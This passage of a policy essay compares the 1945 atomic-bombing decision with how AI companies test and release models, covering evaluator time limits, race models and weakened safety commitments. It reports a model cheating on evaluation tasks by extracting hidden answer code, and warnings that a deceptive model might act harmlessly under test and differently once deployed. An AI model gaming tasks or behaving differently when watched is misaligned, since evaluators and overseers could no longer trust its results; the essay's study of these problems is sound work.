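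Bombs were also scarce. According to the U.S. Army history, two were available by August, the number Groves thought would end the war. A demonstration would have used up one of them. By the schedule that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July, an unsuccessful demonstration might have delayed the second attack by two or three weeks. That delay was serious if, as Newman argued, many people in Asia were dying with every week of war. However, the project was going to explode a bomb in New Mexico anyway, and inviting foreign observers to that test would not have used up another. Parsons had passed such a proposal to Groves in September 1944, but it would have meant revealing the secret and risking a failure in front of the observers.

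The hardest objection to answer is that a demonstration would have been less shocking than an attack on a city. Stimson thought that only a tremendous shock would make the emperor and his military advisers surrender. Hiroshima partly supports him, since the Japanese government did not surrender at once even after losing a city. An explosion on an empty island would probably have impressed it less. But Malloy finds no evidence that the Interim Committee considered how killing large numbers of civilians would bring that government to surrender. The members talked about impressing the inhabitants, who had no say in whether Japan surrendered. And if a demonstration had failed, the Americans could still have attacked a city later.

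Officials had a good case against announcing a demonstration in Japan, and a weaker one against holding it somewhere else or without notice. They had settled the matter by 21 June, before the Trinity test resolved one of their main doubts, and there is no sign that they reopened it. The bombing order came only nine days after the test, and Truman had Groves's full account for just the last four. On 30 July Stimson, in *Stimson Memorandum to Truman*, warned him that the schedule was "progressing so rapidly" that his public statement had to be ready by 1 August.

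The time for deliberation was short largely because officials had chosen to attack with the atomic bomb as soon as possible. The landing on Kyushu was not due until 1 November 1945, more than three months after the Trinity test. Waiting would have had drawbacks, but a few days spent reconsidering would not have delayed the invasion.

### How the surrender terms came apart from the bomb

Before the committee met, several officials had wanted to reconsider the surrender terms. On 25 April, the day of Truman's briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended defining "unconditional surrender" so that the Japanese would not take it to mean national suicide. On 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State and a former ambassador to Japan, asked Truman to promise that the emperor could stay. By Grew's account, Truman said he had been thinking along the same lines, but told him to clear the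 idea with the military chiefs. The same day John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, advised Stimson that the United States could probably get everything it wanted from Japan without using the phrase "unconditional surrender".

The next day's meeting postponed the decision because Stimson could not mention the bomb in front of everyone there. In 1947 he gave Grew another reason, that a concession might have looked weak while hard fighting continued in Okinawa. Malloy doubts this because no account from the time gives Okinawa as the reason, and since the fighting was no secret, Stimson and Marshall had no need to be so mysterious about it. They could also have agreed on terms privately and announced them later.

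Malloy argues that this postponement cut diplomacy off from planning for the bomb at the worst possible moment. Over the next three weeks, while the surrender terms remained unsettled, officials recommended a type of target and Truman approved the Kyushu landing. Stimson returned to the terms on 2 July and suggested telling the Japanese that they might keep "a constitutional monarchy under her present dynasty." At Potsdam he urged Truman to give them this assurance before using the bomb, with a second, heavier warning if they held out. Truman and Byrnes refused. Malloy believes that by then the number of issues at the conference, the continuing war and the approaching Soviet attack had made it nearly impossible to rethink the terms.

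Time pressure explains the postponement on 29 May better than it explains Potsdam. Officials had eight weeks between the postponement and the Potsdam Declaration, and they used them. The documents Burr collected show McCloy helping to draft a proclamation in late June and State Department officials arguing fiercely about the emperor on 7 July. Cordell Hull, a former Secretary of State, then sent his objections to the promise to Byrnes, who was already inclined to reject it. Truman had told his advisers on 18 June that he did not feel he could do anything then to change public opinion about unconditional surrender. The promise failed mainly because powerful people opposed it, and they might have opposed it just as firmly at a quieter conference.

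The promise also might not have worked. The historian Herbert Bix thinks Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even if Truman had made it.

### Would more time have changed the outcome?

By the summer of 1945 the Manhattan Project had been running for three years, so a lack of time does not easily explain the failure to ask whether the bomb should be used. One scientist recalled that in the early days he and his colleagues "spent little time thinking about the possible effects" of the bomb. Some officials did look ahead, but they were worrying about the world after the war. In September 1944 Bush and Conant wrote to Stimson about a future arms race, hydrogen bombs and the need for international inspection.

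Stimson's attention was more limited than the time available. In February 1945 he admitted that he had never studied the campaign against Japan as he had the war in Europe. He did not resolve to make the bomb his "primary occupation" until 28 May, four days before the committee formally recommended using it.

Secrecy did even more to keep people from asking questions. The U.S. Army history reports that strategic planners never considered atomic weapons, because so few people knew about them. The planners therefore left the bomb out when they compared an invasion with a blockade. One brigadier general who innocently suggested that the Army look into atomic energy was intensively investigated.

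Even those who knew about the bomb were reluctant to discuss it. At the White House on 18 June, Stimson told Truman that he still hoped for "some fruitful accomplishment through other means" than invasion, but the bomb does not appear in the minutes. McCloy later said that when he brought it up, it "caused a sense of shock even among that select group." Accounts differ on what he proposed. He remembered suggesting a promise about the emperor, followed if necessary by a warning about the bomb. Burr cites another version in which he simply asked, "Why not use the bomb?"

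An extra month with the same people and the same secrecy rules would probably have led to the same result. Bringing Grew into the meeting of 31 May might have helped more, though this is easy to overstate because Stimson and Marshall, who put off the discussion, already knew about both the surrender terms and the bomb. Nagasaki is the exception, because the attacks were only three days apart and even well-informed officials had little time to learn what the first bomb had done.

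### How long outsiders get to test an AI model

AI companies do formally consider whether to release a model, but the people deciding may not have enough time or information. Before a release, a company tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and often gives outside evaluators access.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Outside testers had much longer. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, they had access to various versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch. The two figures are compatible because the outside testers worked partly on unfinished versions.

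In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days for tests that had once taken months. Someone who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the paper that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time on existing tests, but it helps less with problems that nobody has yet thought to test for.

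Companies have since published more about how long outside testers get. The periods below come from a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
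| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

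The list leaves out tests of undisclosed length, so it can't establish an industry average. It doesn't show a steady decline either, since METR had longer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. But the periods are short by the standard of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The GPT-5 testing period came closest, because METR received a first version four weeks before the release.

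Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators given three weeks or less can run standard tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They may then miss a dangerous ability, or overestimate one because they had no time to check. Longer periods also have drawbacks, since the developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators, the release may slip, and the model may change so much that the evaluators test the wrong version.

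Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest recent case of evaluators running out of time. Anthropic gave the safety group Apollo Research a first version on 24 January 2026. Apollo said the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic went ahead on its own judgement and released the model on 5 February. It published its own report on the risk of sabotage by the model on 10 February (Anthropic, 2026), though it may have finished the analysis earlier. There is no evidence that Apollo would have found a reason to stop the release.

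### Access and information

More days would not solve every problem evaluators have. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with unusually good access, including a version without the usual safeguards and the model's raw written reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

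METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress. That was probably a reasonable judgement, but it depended on information from the company whose model METR was evaluating. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. METR says the review was for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

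A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of deception could appear harmless to evaluators and then act differently once deployed. It argued that outsiders need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Lengthening a test that uses only the model's answers might not help, because all the answers could mislead in the same way.

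Companies have begun to offer more access, though not always as much as they promised. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme it announced in November looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reported doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Governments can restrict access too, as the Trump administration did when it asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Like the secrecy rules of 1945, the request kept out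 people who might have noticed problems, however much time the schedule allowed.

A fixed minimum period would at least stop a launch date from shortening the tests. In November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. It could keep training the model during that time, and the auditor could make an exception in an emergency. The scheme covers use inside the company, which begins before most outside tests do. Ten days may be too short, since Apollo had its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and still could not assess it. Ninety days would allow much more thorough testing, but if one company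 waited that long on its own, its rivals might not wait.

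## Competitive pressure: rivals, real and imagined

Competitive pressure is the loss that a company or government expects if it acts later than a rival. For example, a developer that tests a model for 90 days while its rivals keep releasing theirs expects to lose customers. Because this pressure depends on expectations, a company or government can feel it even when the rival is far behind or isn't racing.

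A race to build a weapon is different from a race to use it. A country that fears an enemy's atomic bomb has a good reason to want its own, because the threat of retaliation may stop the enemy from attacking. It has a reason to use the bomb quickly only if the enemy is about to strike or some other event will soon make the bomb less valuable. The two races are more closely linked with AI, because a company earns nothing from customers until it releases a model. But a company can still try to build the best model without trying to be the first to release one.

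### No other country had a bomb

The United States started building the atomic bomb because it feared Germany, but that fear doesn't explain why it bombed Hiroshima. In August 1945 no other country was close to having an atomic weapon. Germany had surrendered, and Japan had no prospect of building one. The Soviet Union, despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project, did not test a bomb until 29 August 1949. The Americans could have waited a year without any risk that another country would use one first.

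American officials knew well before Germany surrendered that it had failed to build an atomic bomb. An intelligence mission, Alsos, followed the Allied armies to find out what German physicists had done. In November 1944 it captured papers in Strasbourg showing that they were far from building a weapon. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later recalled telling an Army officer it was wonderful that the Americans would not have to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it.

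### The Soviet deadline

The Soviet Union's planned entry into the war against Japan did set one deadline in August 1945. Stalin had promised in February to join the war two or three months after Germany's defeat, and on 17 July he told Truman he would do so by the middle of August. If Japan surrendered before then, the Soviets might gain less territory in Asia and have less say in the peace.

Byrnes seems to have felt this pressure most strongly. His aide Walter Brown wrote in his diary on 24 July that Byrnes was hoping for time and expected Japan to surrender after the atomic bombing, before the Soviets could share much in the victory. Four days later the Secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal, recorded that Byrnes was "most anxious" to finish with Japan before the Russians got in. Byrnes was particularly concerned about Dairen and Port Arthur, two ports in Manchuria.

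Diplomacy with the Soviets also affected the date of the Trinity test. Truman told Stimson on 6 June that he had put off the Potsdam conference until mid-July to give the project more time, and Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Los Alamos had been under "incredible pressure" to test before the conference began. But the purpose was to strengthen Truman's position in the talks with Stalin, and a successful test was enough for that.

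The schedule for the attack shows much less sign of the Soviet deadline. The first gun-type bomb was ready about 1 August, as Groves had predicted, and bad weather then delayed the mission for several days, so the crew could hardly have flown sooner, whatever Byrnes wanted. The order of 25 July did not mention the Soviets. A day before the Soviet Union declared war, the team on Tinian moved the second mission forward because of the weather.

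Marshall doubted that speed would achieve much. He told Stimson on 23 July that even if Japan surrendered to the Americans first, the Soviets could march into Manchuria and take roughly what they wanted. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the bomb hurried the Soviets. In his account, Stalin feared that Japan would surrender before he had joined the war, and after Hiroshima he brought his attack forward by two days.

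The deadline probably changed the date of the bombing by a few days at most. It mattered more as a reason not to stop. Byrnes could have cited it against any proposal to wait until September to see whether diplomacy worked, but there is no sign that anyone in authority proposed this after Trinity.

### Racing against nobody

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that the United States twice raced all-out against an opponent that had decided not to race. The German case goes back to the letter Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941. By Belfield's dates, Hitler decided against a German programme in June 1942, the same month Roosevelt's advisers recommended greatly expanding the American one. The Germans thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the raw materials and workers for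 other weapons. Their leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, also could not rule out that an explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

The other case is the "missile gap". On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Gaither Report, written for President Dwight Eisenhower, warned on 7 November that the United States was falling behind. American intelligence came to expect several hundred Soviet missiles by 1961. According to Belfield, though, the Soviets had decided in 1958 against building a large force. A new American estimate in 1961 put the number at four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Belfield takes these figures from Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, and who later wrote that the fear "was based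 on illusion."

Belfield thinks these mistakes brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by around five years. The decade is an untestable guess about what peacetime governments would have funded. Belfield's claim that secrecy made both mistakes harder to correct is better supported. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos, and officials sidelined the Army and Navy analysts who doubted the missile gap.

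In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. People who don't know what an enemy is doing have to weigh the possible outcomes, and in 1942 one of those was that Hitler alone would have atomic bombs. If American leaders had given this, say, a one in ten chance, the project would have been cheap insurance at about nine days of war spending. Belfield had already granted that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. The essay also describes a case where intelligence underestimated a rival. American analysts expected the Soviets to take about ten years to build a bomb, but the Soviets took four. Another reader objected that Belfield's lessons didn't reflect such cases, and Belfield agreed that two cautionary tales can't show which error is more common.

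The insurance argument is a good defence of starting the project, but it weakens as evidence about the enemy comes in, and in neither case did better evidence stop the work. It is also an argument for owning a bomb rather than using one. Even if Germany had built a bomb, the United States would have needed its own to deter Hitler, and dropping it on Japan would not have protected anyone against him.

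### How a race makes people careless

Where the rivals are real, a simple model shows how they can push each other into taking risks that none of them wants. In the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. It has four main quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is small, no team can be far ahead on skill, so skipping precautions is an effective way to get in front.
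- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everybody. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. The model assumes the teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

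Suppose two companies, A and B, know each other's positions. Full testing takes ten weeks, and each week a company skips adds ten percentage points to the chance of disaster. A finished its model two weeks before B, and each company considers the other's success half as good as its own, so *e* is 0.5.

If A tests for all ten weeks, B can release first by testing for slightly less than eight. B would then have nearly an 80 per cent chance of success, worth almost 0.8, while letting A win safely is worth only 0.5. So B plans to cut its testing, A cuts its own to stay ahead, and they keep responding to each other's cuts until A is down to four weeks. To overtake A now, B would have to test for less than two weeks, which gives a payoff of at most 0.2. Letting A win is also worth 0.2 to B, because A has a 40 per cent chance of success and B values that success at half, so B gains nothing by cutting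 further. A releases first, with a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster, although both companies would have preferred a race in which A tested fully.

The length of A's testing is its lead divided by *e*, up to the full ten weeks:

| A's lead over B | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 weeks of testing | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
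| 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

A spends the least time testing when B is close behind and both companies badly want to avoid losing to each other. Adding companies usually increases the risk of disaster. If no company knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety for *n* companies is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, two companies would both test fully, three would accept a 33 per cent chance of disaster, and five would accept a 60 per cent chance.

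Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the risk of disaster. With the same numbers and two companies, the chance of disaster is zero if neither company knows its own capability or the other's, averages about 56 per cent if each knows only its own, and averages about 42 per cent if each knows both. A company that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether a cut in testing would change the result, so a cut is less tempting.

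This seems to contradict Belfield, who wants governments to learn more about their rivals. But the teams in the model all know that they are in a race, whereas American leaders in 1942 did not know that they had no serious rival. If they had known, they would have been like a company with a lead of several years, which has no reason to skip precautions. Whether good information reassures or alarms a leader therefore depends on how far behind the rival is.

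The model fits an ordinary product launch poorly because it assumes that only the winner's AI counts, that one failure ruins everyone, and that precautions never make the product more attractive. In practice, the second company to release an AI product still finds customers, and some of them will pay for reliability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. The model therefore applies best to companies that think the first to reach some milestone, such as AI that can do AI research by itself, will stay ahead for good.

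### Testing the idea on people

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development each round. The unsafe choice paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it added to the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. This risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

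The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players took about as many unsafe steps when the risk could reach 90 per cent as when it could reach 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 players. A player was clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had just done so. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain, because it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Since the researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, other people need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on either finding.

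### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that safety research will always reduce the danger when rivals compete. In its model, two countries compete to deploy a risky technology. Each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can make.

Suppose the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one a 30 per cent chance. A country that finds 30 per cent too dangerous deploys the weaker version. Researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 15 per cent, and the country decides that this risk is worth taking. It now runs three times the risk it did before, an effect economists call risk compensation. The other country may also feel that it has to deploy its own most powerful version. If the researchers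 had cut the risk to 3 per cent, everyone would have been safer, so the problem is with partial improvements.

The effect occurs only if the powerful version was previously too dangerous to deploy. Countries that hate each other enough may deploy it regardless, and then any improvement helps. Stafford and colleagues also found that a rival who is somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one who is level. When enmity is high, a country that is behind but still capable will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, though it might be more careful if it caught up. A country hopelessly far behind has little reason to take the risk.

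An AI developer could behave the same way. With better safeguards against misuse, it might offer the public a model that it would otherwise have kept for selected customers. The wider release also brings benefits, so it would not necessarily be a mistake, but this possibility makes a company's spending on safety weak evidence that its releases are getting safer.

### What companies plan to do if a rival goes first

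Some AI companies have written competition into their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, lets the company adjust its own requirements, which here means lowering them, if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. Apart from this clause, the company's Safety Advisory Group considers what other developers have deployed when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

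The clause drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2025) reported objections and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) went further, arguing that nothing in the framework guarantees that OpenAI will reduce any risk.

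The clause is better designed than its critics suggest in that it requires proof of what a rival has done, so a rumour like the missile gap should not be enough to trigger it. It also can't produce the downward spiral of the two-company example by itself. If two companies had the same clause, neither could use it against the other for long, because each would have to stay the more careful of the two. The danger comes from a third company with hardly any safeguards, because OpenAI could then reduce its own to very little and still be "more protective". It would be relying on its own judgement that overall risk had not gone up. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly announced ever using the clause.

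OpenAI may soon change these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework because its model Astra had come close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra had crossed that threshold but still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. Google DeepMind took a similar position to OpenAI's in its February 2025 framework, which said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too.

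Anthropic made the largest change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic says in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

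That argument could be correct, but every company in a race can make it. Anthropic rewrote a promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, and it acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen."

Anthropic replaced the promise with two that depend on its place in the race and apply to models advanced enough to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. If Anthropic clearly has such a model first, it will delay until it can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, provided that it keeps its lead. If all the competitors at that level have strong protections, it will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. The policy roughly follows the table above, with full precautions when the lead is long and no firm commitment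 when it is short.

### Launch dates and Chinese models

Rivals influence when companies release models. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In December 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought forward the release of GPT-5.2 in response to Google's Gemini 3. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models within minutes of each other, after Anthropic had reportedly moved its launch 15 minutes earlier.

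A change of fifteen minutes can't have affected anybody's safety. Companies in many industries try to spoil each other's announcements, and a developer may hold a finished model for weeks while waiting for a good day to release it. Evidence that competition led a company to accept more risk is rarer and more important. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products and to speed up its reviews. Google had built comparable chatbots earlier but had been slow to offer them to the public. ChatGPT's release seems to have changed how Google weighed risk as well as its schedule.

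Chinese developers add a different kind of pressure, because many of them publish their models' weights. DeepSeek did so with its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Sam Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases," meaning bring them forward. A few days later he said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August it published the weights of two, its first open language models since 2019. Competition pushed OpenAI towards the one kind of release that it can't take back, but did not remove all caution. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, because it could not recall the weights once they were published.

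Politicians have since added to the pressure from customers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They called this a security risk and recommended building up American open models. An American developer that prefers to keep its weights private now has to worry about losing customers and looking unpatriotic.

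### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could escape the race by building trust, merging, or agreeing to take more care than each would take alone. In the two-company example, both companies are better off if they agree that A will test for ten weeks and B will not overtake it. But competition law exists largely to stop companies from agreeing to hold back products.

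On 18 September 2026, people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that the companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

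The subscribers may find their case hard to prove. American courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements by several executives don't amount to one. The suit could still discourage companies from making the kind of agreement that would help. Slowing down alone puts a company at the greatest competitive disadvantage, yet a lawyer can safely recommend it to a chief executive and has to be much more careful about a joint slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance might be enough for agreements about testing, but probably not for an agreement to delay products, which looks more like cartel behavior. A government could also require every company to test for the same period, which would make an agreement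 unnecessary.

### Does competition create the other forces?

In August 1945 no rival could have used a bomb first, yet momentum, bureaucratic commitment, pressure to account for spending and hurried deliberation were all present. These conditions therefore do not require competition, but fear of Germany had helped to produce them. To get a working weapon quickly, the project's leaders built several kinds of plant at once, which greatly increased the sum that officials later worried about explaining to Congress. Oppenheimer put aside the underwater bomb for the same reason. By the time Germany surrendered, the plants, the design and the secrecy rules were in place, and none of them still depended on the threat of a German bomb.

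AI companies have real rivals who are still racing, so competition probably matters more to their releases than it did to the bombing of Hiroshima. Three of the four forces would exist without competition, though it strengthens them. A company with no competitors would still have lenders to repay, engineers who rely on its newest model, and executives who can overrule the safety staff. The fourth force, time pressure on testing, may well come mostly from competition. A monopolist that tests for an extra month loses a month's revenue from the new model but keeps most of its customers, while a company with close rivals may lose the customers too. Competition is also the stated reason for Anthropic's weaker promises.

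There is little direct evidence that competition shortens testing. In miclchen's list of testing times, the shortest periods belong to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as a rival's model, and GPT-4.5, which came out three days after one. The timing suggests that competition shortened these tests, but some rival releases a model almost every week, so a long test would often have ended close to a competitor's launch too. Internal schedules would be more informative. If a company had planned six weeks of tests and cut them to two after learning a rival's launch date, the cause would be fairly clear.

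## Restraint: weapons and AI systems that were built and held back

Rivalry can also keep a weapon out of use. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas, and each feared that the other would use it, but neither used it on the battlefield. Such restraint counts against the claim that powerful weapons get used once they are built.

| Weapon | Was the owner at war? | Did the owner use it? | Leading explanation |
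|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas, 1915–18 | Yes | Yes, on both sides | Hope of breaking the trench deadlock, then retaliation |
| Japanese poison gas in China, 1937–45 | Yes | Yes | China could not retaliate in kind |
| Poison gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Not in battle | Fear of retaliation, and armies that disliked gas |
| German nerve agents, 1942–45 | Yes | No | Belief that the Allies had them too |
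| Japanese biological weapons in China | Yes | Yes | China could not retaliate in kind |
| British anthrax, 1942–45 | Yes | No | Britain kept it for retaliation |
| American nuclear weapons in Korea, 1950–53 | Yes | No | Disputed: few good targets, fear of a wider war, Truman's revulsion |
| Nuclear weapons since 1953 | Often | No | Fear of retaliation between nuclear powers; disputed in other wars |

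German troops began large-scale gas warfare in April 1915, when they released chlorine near Ypres, Belgium. The Allies used gas themselves within months, and by 1918 it had killed roughly 90,000 people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep them. Italy ratified it and then used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935. Japan signed it without ratifying it, and the Japanese army used several kinds of gas in China. In June 1942 Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if this continued. Apart from isolated incidents, the Japanese never used gas against American troops, who could have retaliated with far more of it.

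Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale in its death camps, so its restraint extended only to combat. Even that restraint is surprising, because Germany had a chemical weapon that its enemies lacked. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist looking for insecticides, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, and a German factory later made about 12,000 tons of it. According to Otto Ambros, a chemical company executive, Hitler said in May 1943 that Germany had a monopoly on tabun, and Ambros replied that the Allies probably knew about it too. Ambros gave this account after the war, when he had good reason to present himself as a moderating influence. If his account is true, Germany became more cautious because it overestimated its enemy's weapons, the same mistake that had made the Americans hurry to build the atomic bomb.

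Biological weapons have also been both used and held back. Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo in 1940. Britain made five million anthrax-laced cattle cakes to infect German herds if Germany used biological weapons first. It never used the cakes and destroyed them after the war.

### Why leaders hold weapons back

Fear of retaliation explains much of this record. Ethiopia, China and the Kurdish civilians whom Iraq attacked in 1988 had no gas to retaliate with. But this fear can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and Germany could also bomb each other's cities, and fear of reprisals did not stop either for long. It also doesn't explain why nuclear powers have held back against enemies without nuclear weapons, even in wars they lost, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

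Perhaps the weapons were not worth using. Gas drifts with the wind, masks protect against much of it, and an army that contaminates ground has to cross it afterwards, which was a serious drawback for German generals who planned to win by moving fast. This explanation is less convincing for tabun, because Allied soldiers had no warning of what it was and it can kill through the skin.

Other scholars emphasise moral prohibition. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), traced the taboo on gas to a declaration made at The Hague in 1899, when governments promised not to fire shells designed only to spread asphyxiating gas, though nobody yet had a usable shell of that kind. The promise did not prevent gas warfare in 1915, but Price argues that gas came to need a special justification that high explosive did not. Nina Tannenwald similarly found, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), that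 an inhibition absent in 1945 grew over the following decades until American officials hardly considered nuclear weapons a normal option.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro compared gas with two other kinds of warfare that governments had tried to limit before 1939, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. The limits on gas held, but the other two collapsed. Legro attributed this to military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. British airmen believed in bombing and German submariners believed in sinking merchant ships, but no major service had made gas central to its plans or identity. Legro's explanation fits the atomic bomb well, since the bomb was given in 1945 to an air force that was already destroying cities.

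### Gas and the bomb in the same summer

The United States had both gas and atomic bombs in the summer of 1945, which allows an unusually close comparison. On 29 May, Marshall favoured a military target for the atomic bomb and, in the same conversation, suggested using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance on the islands. He thought gas no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. The Americans did not use it, even though Germany had surrendered and could no longer retaliate against British cities, and Japan had little gas to respond with.

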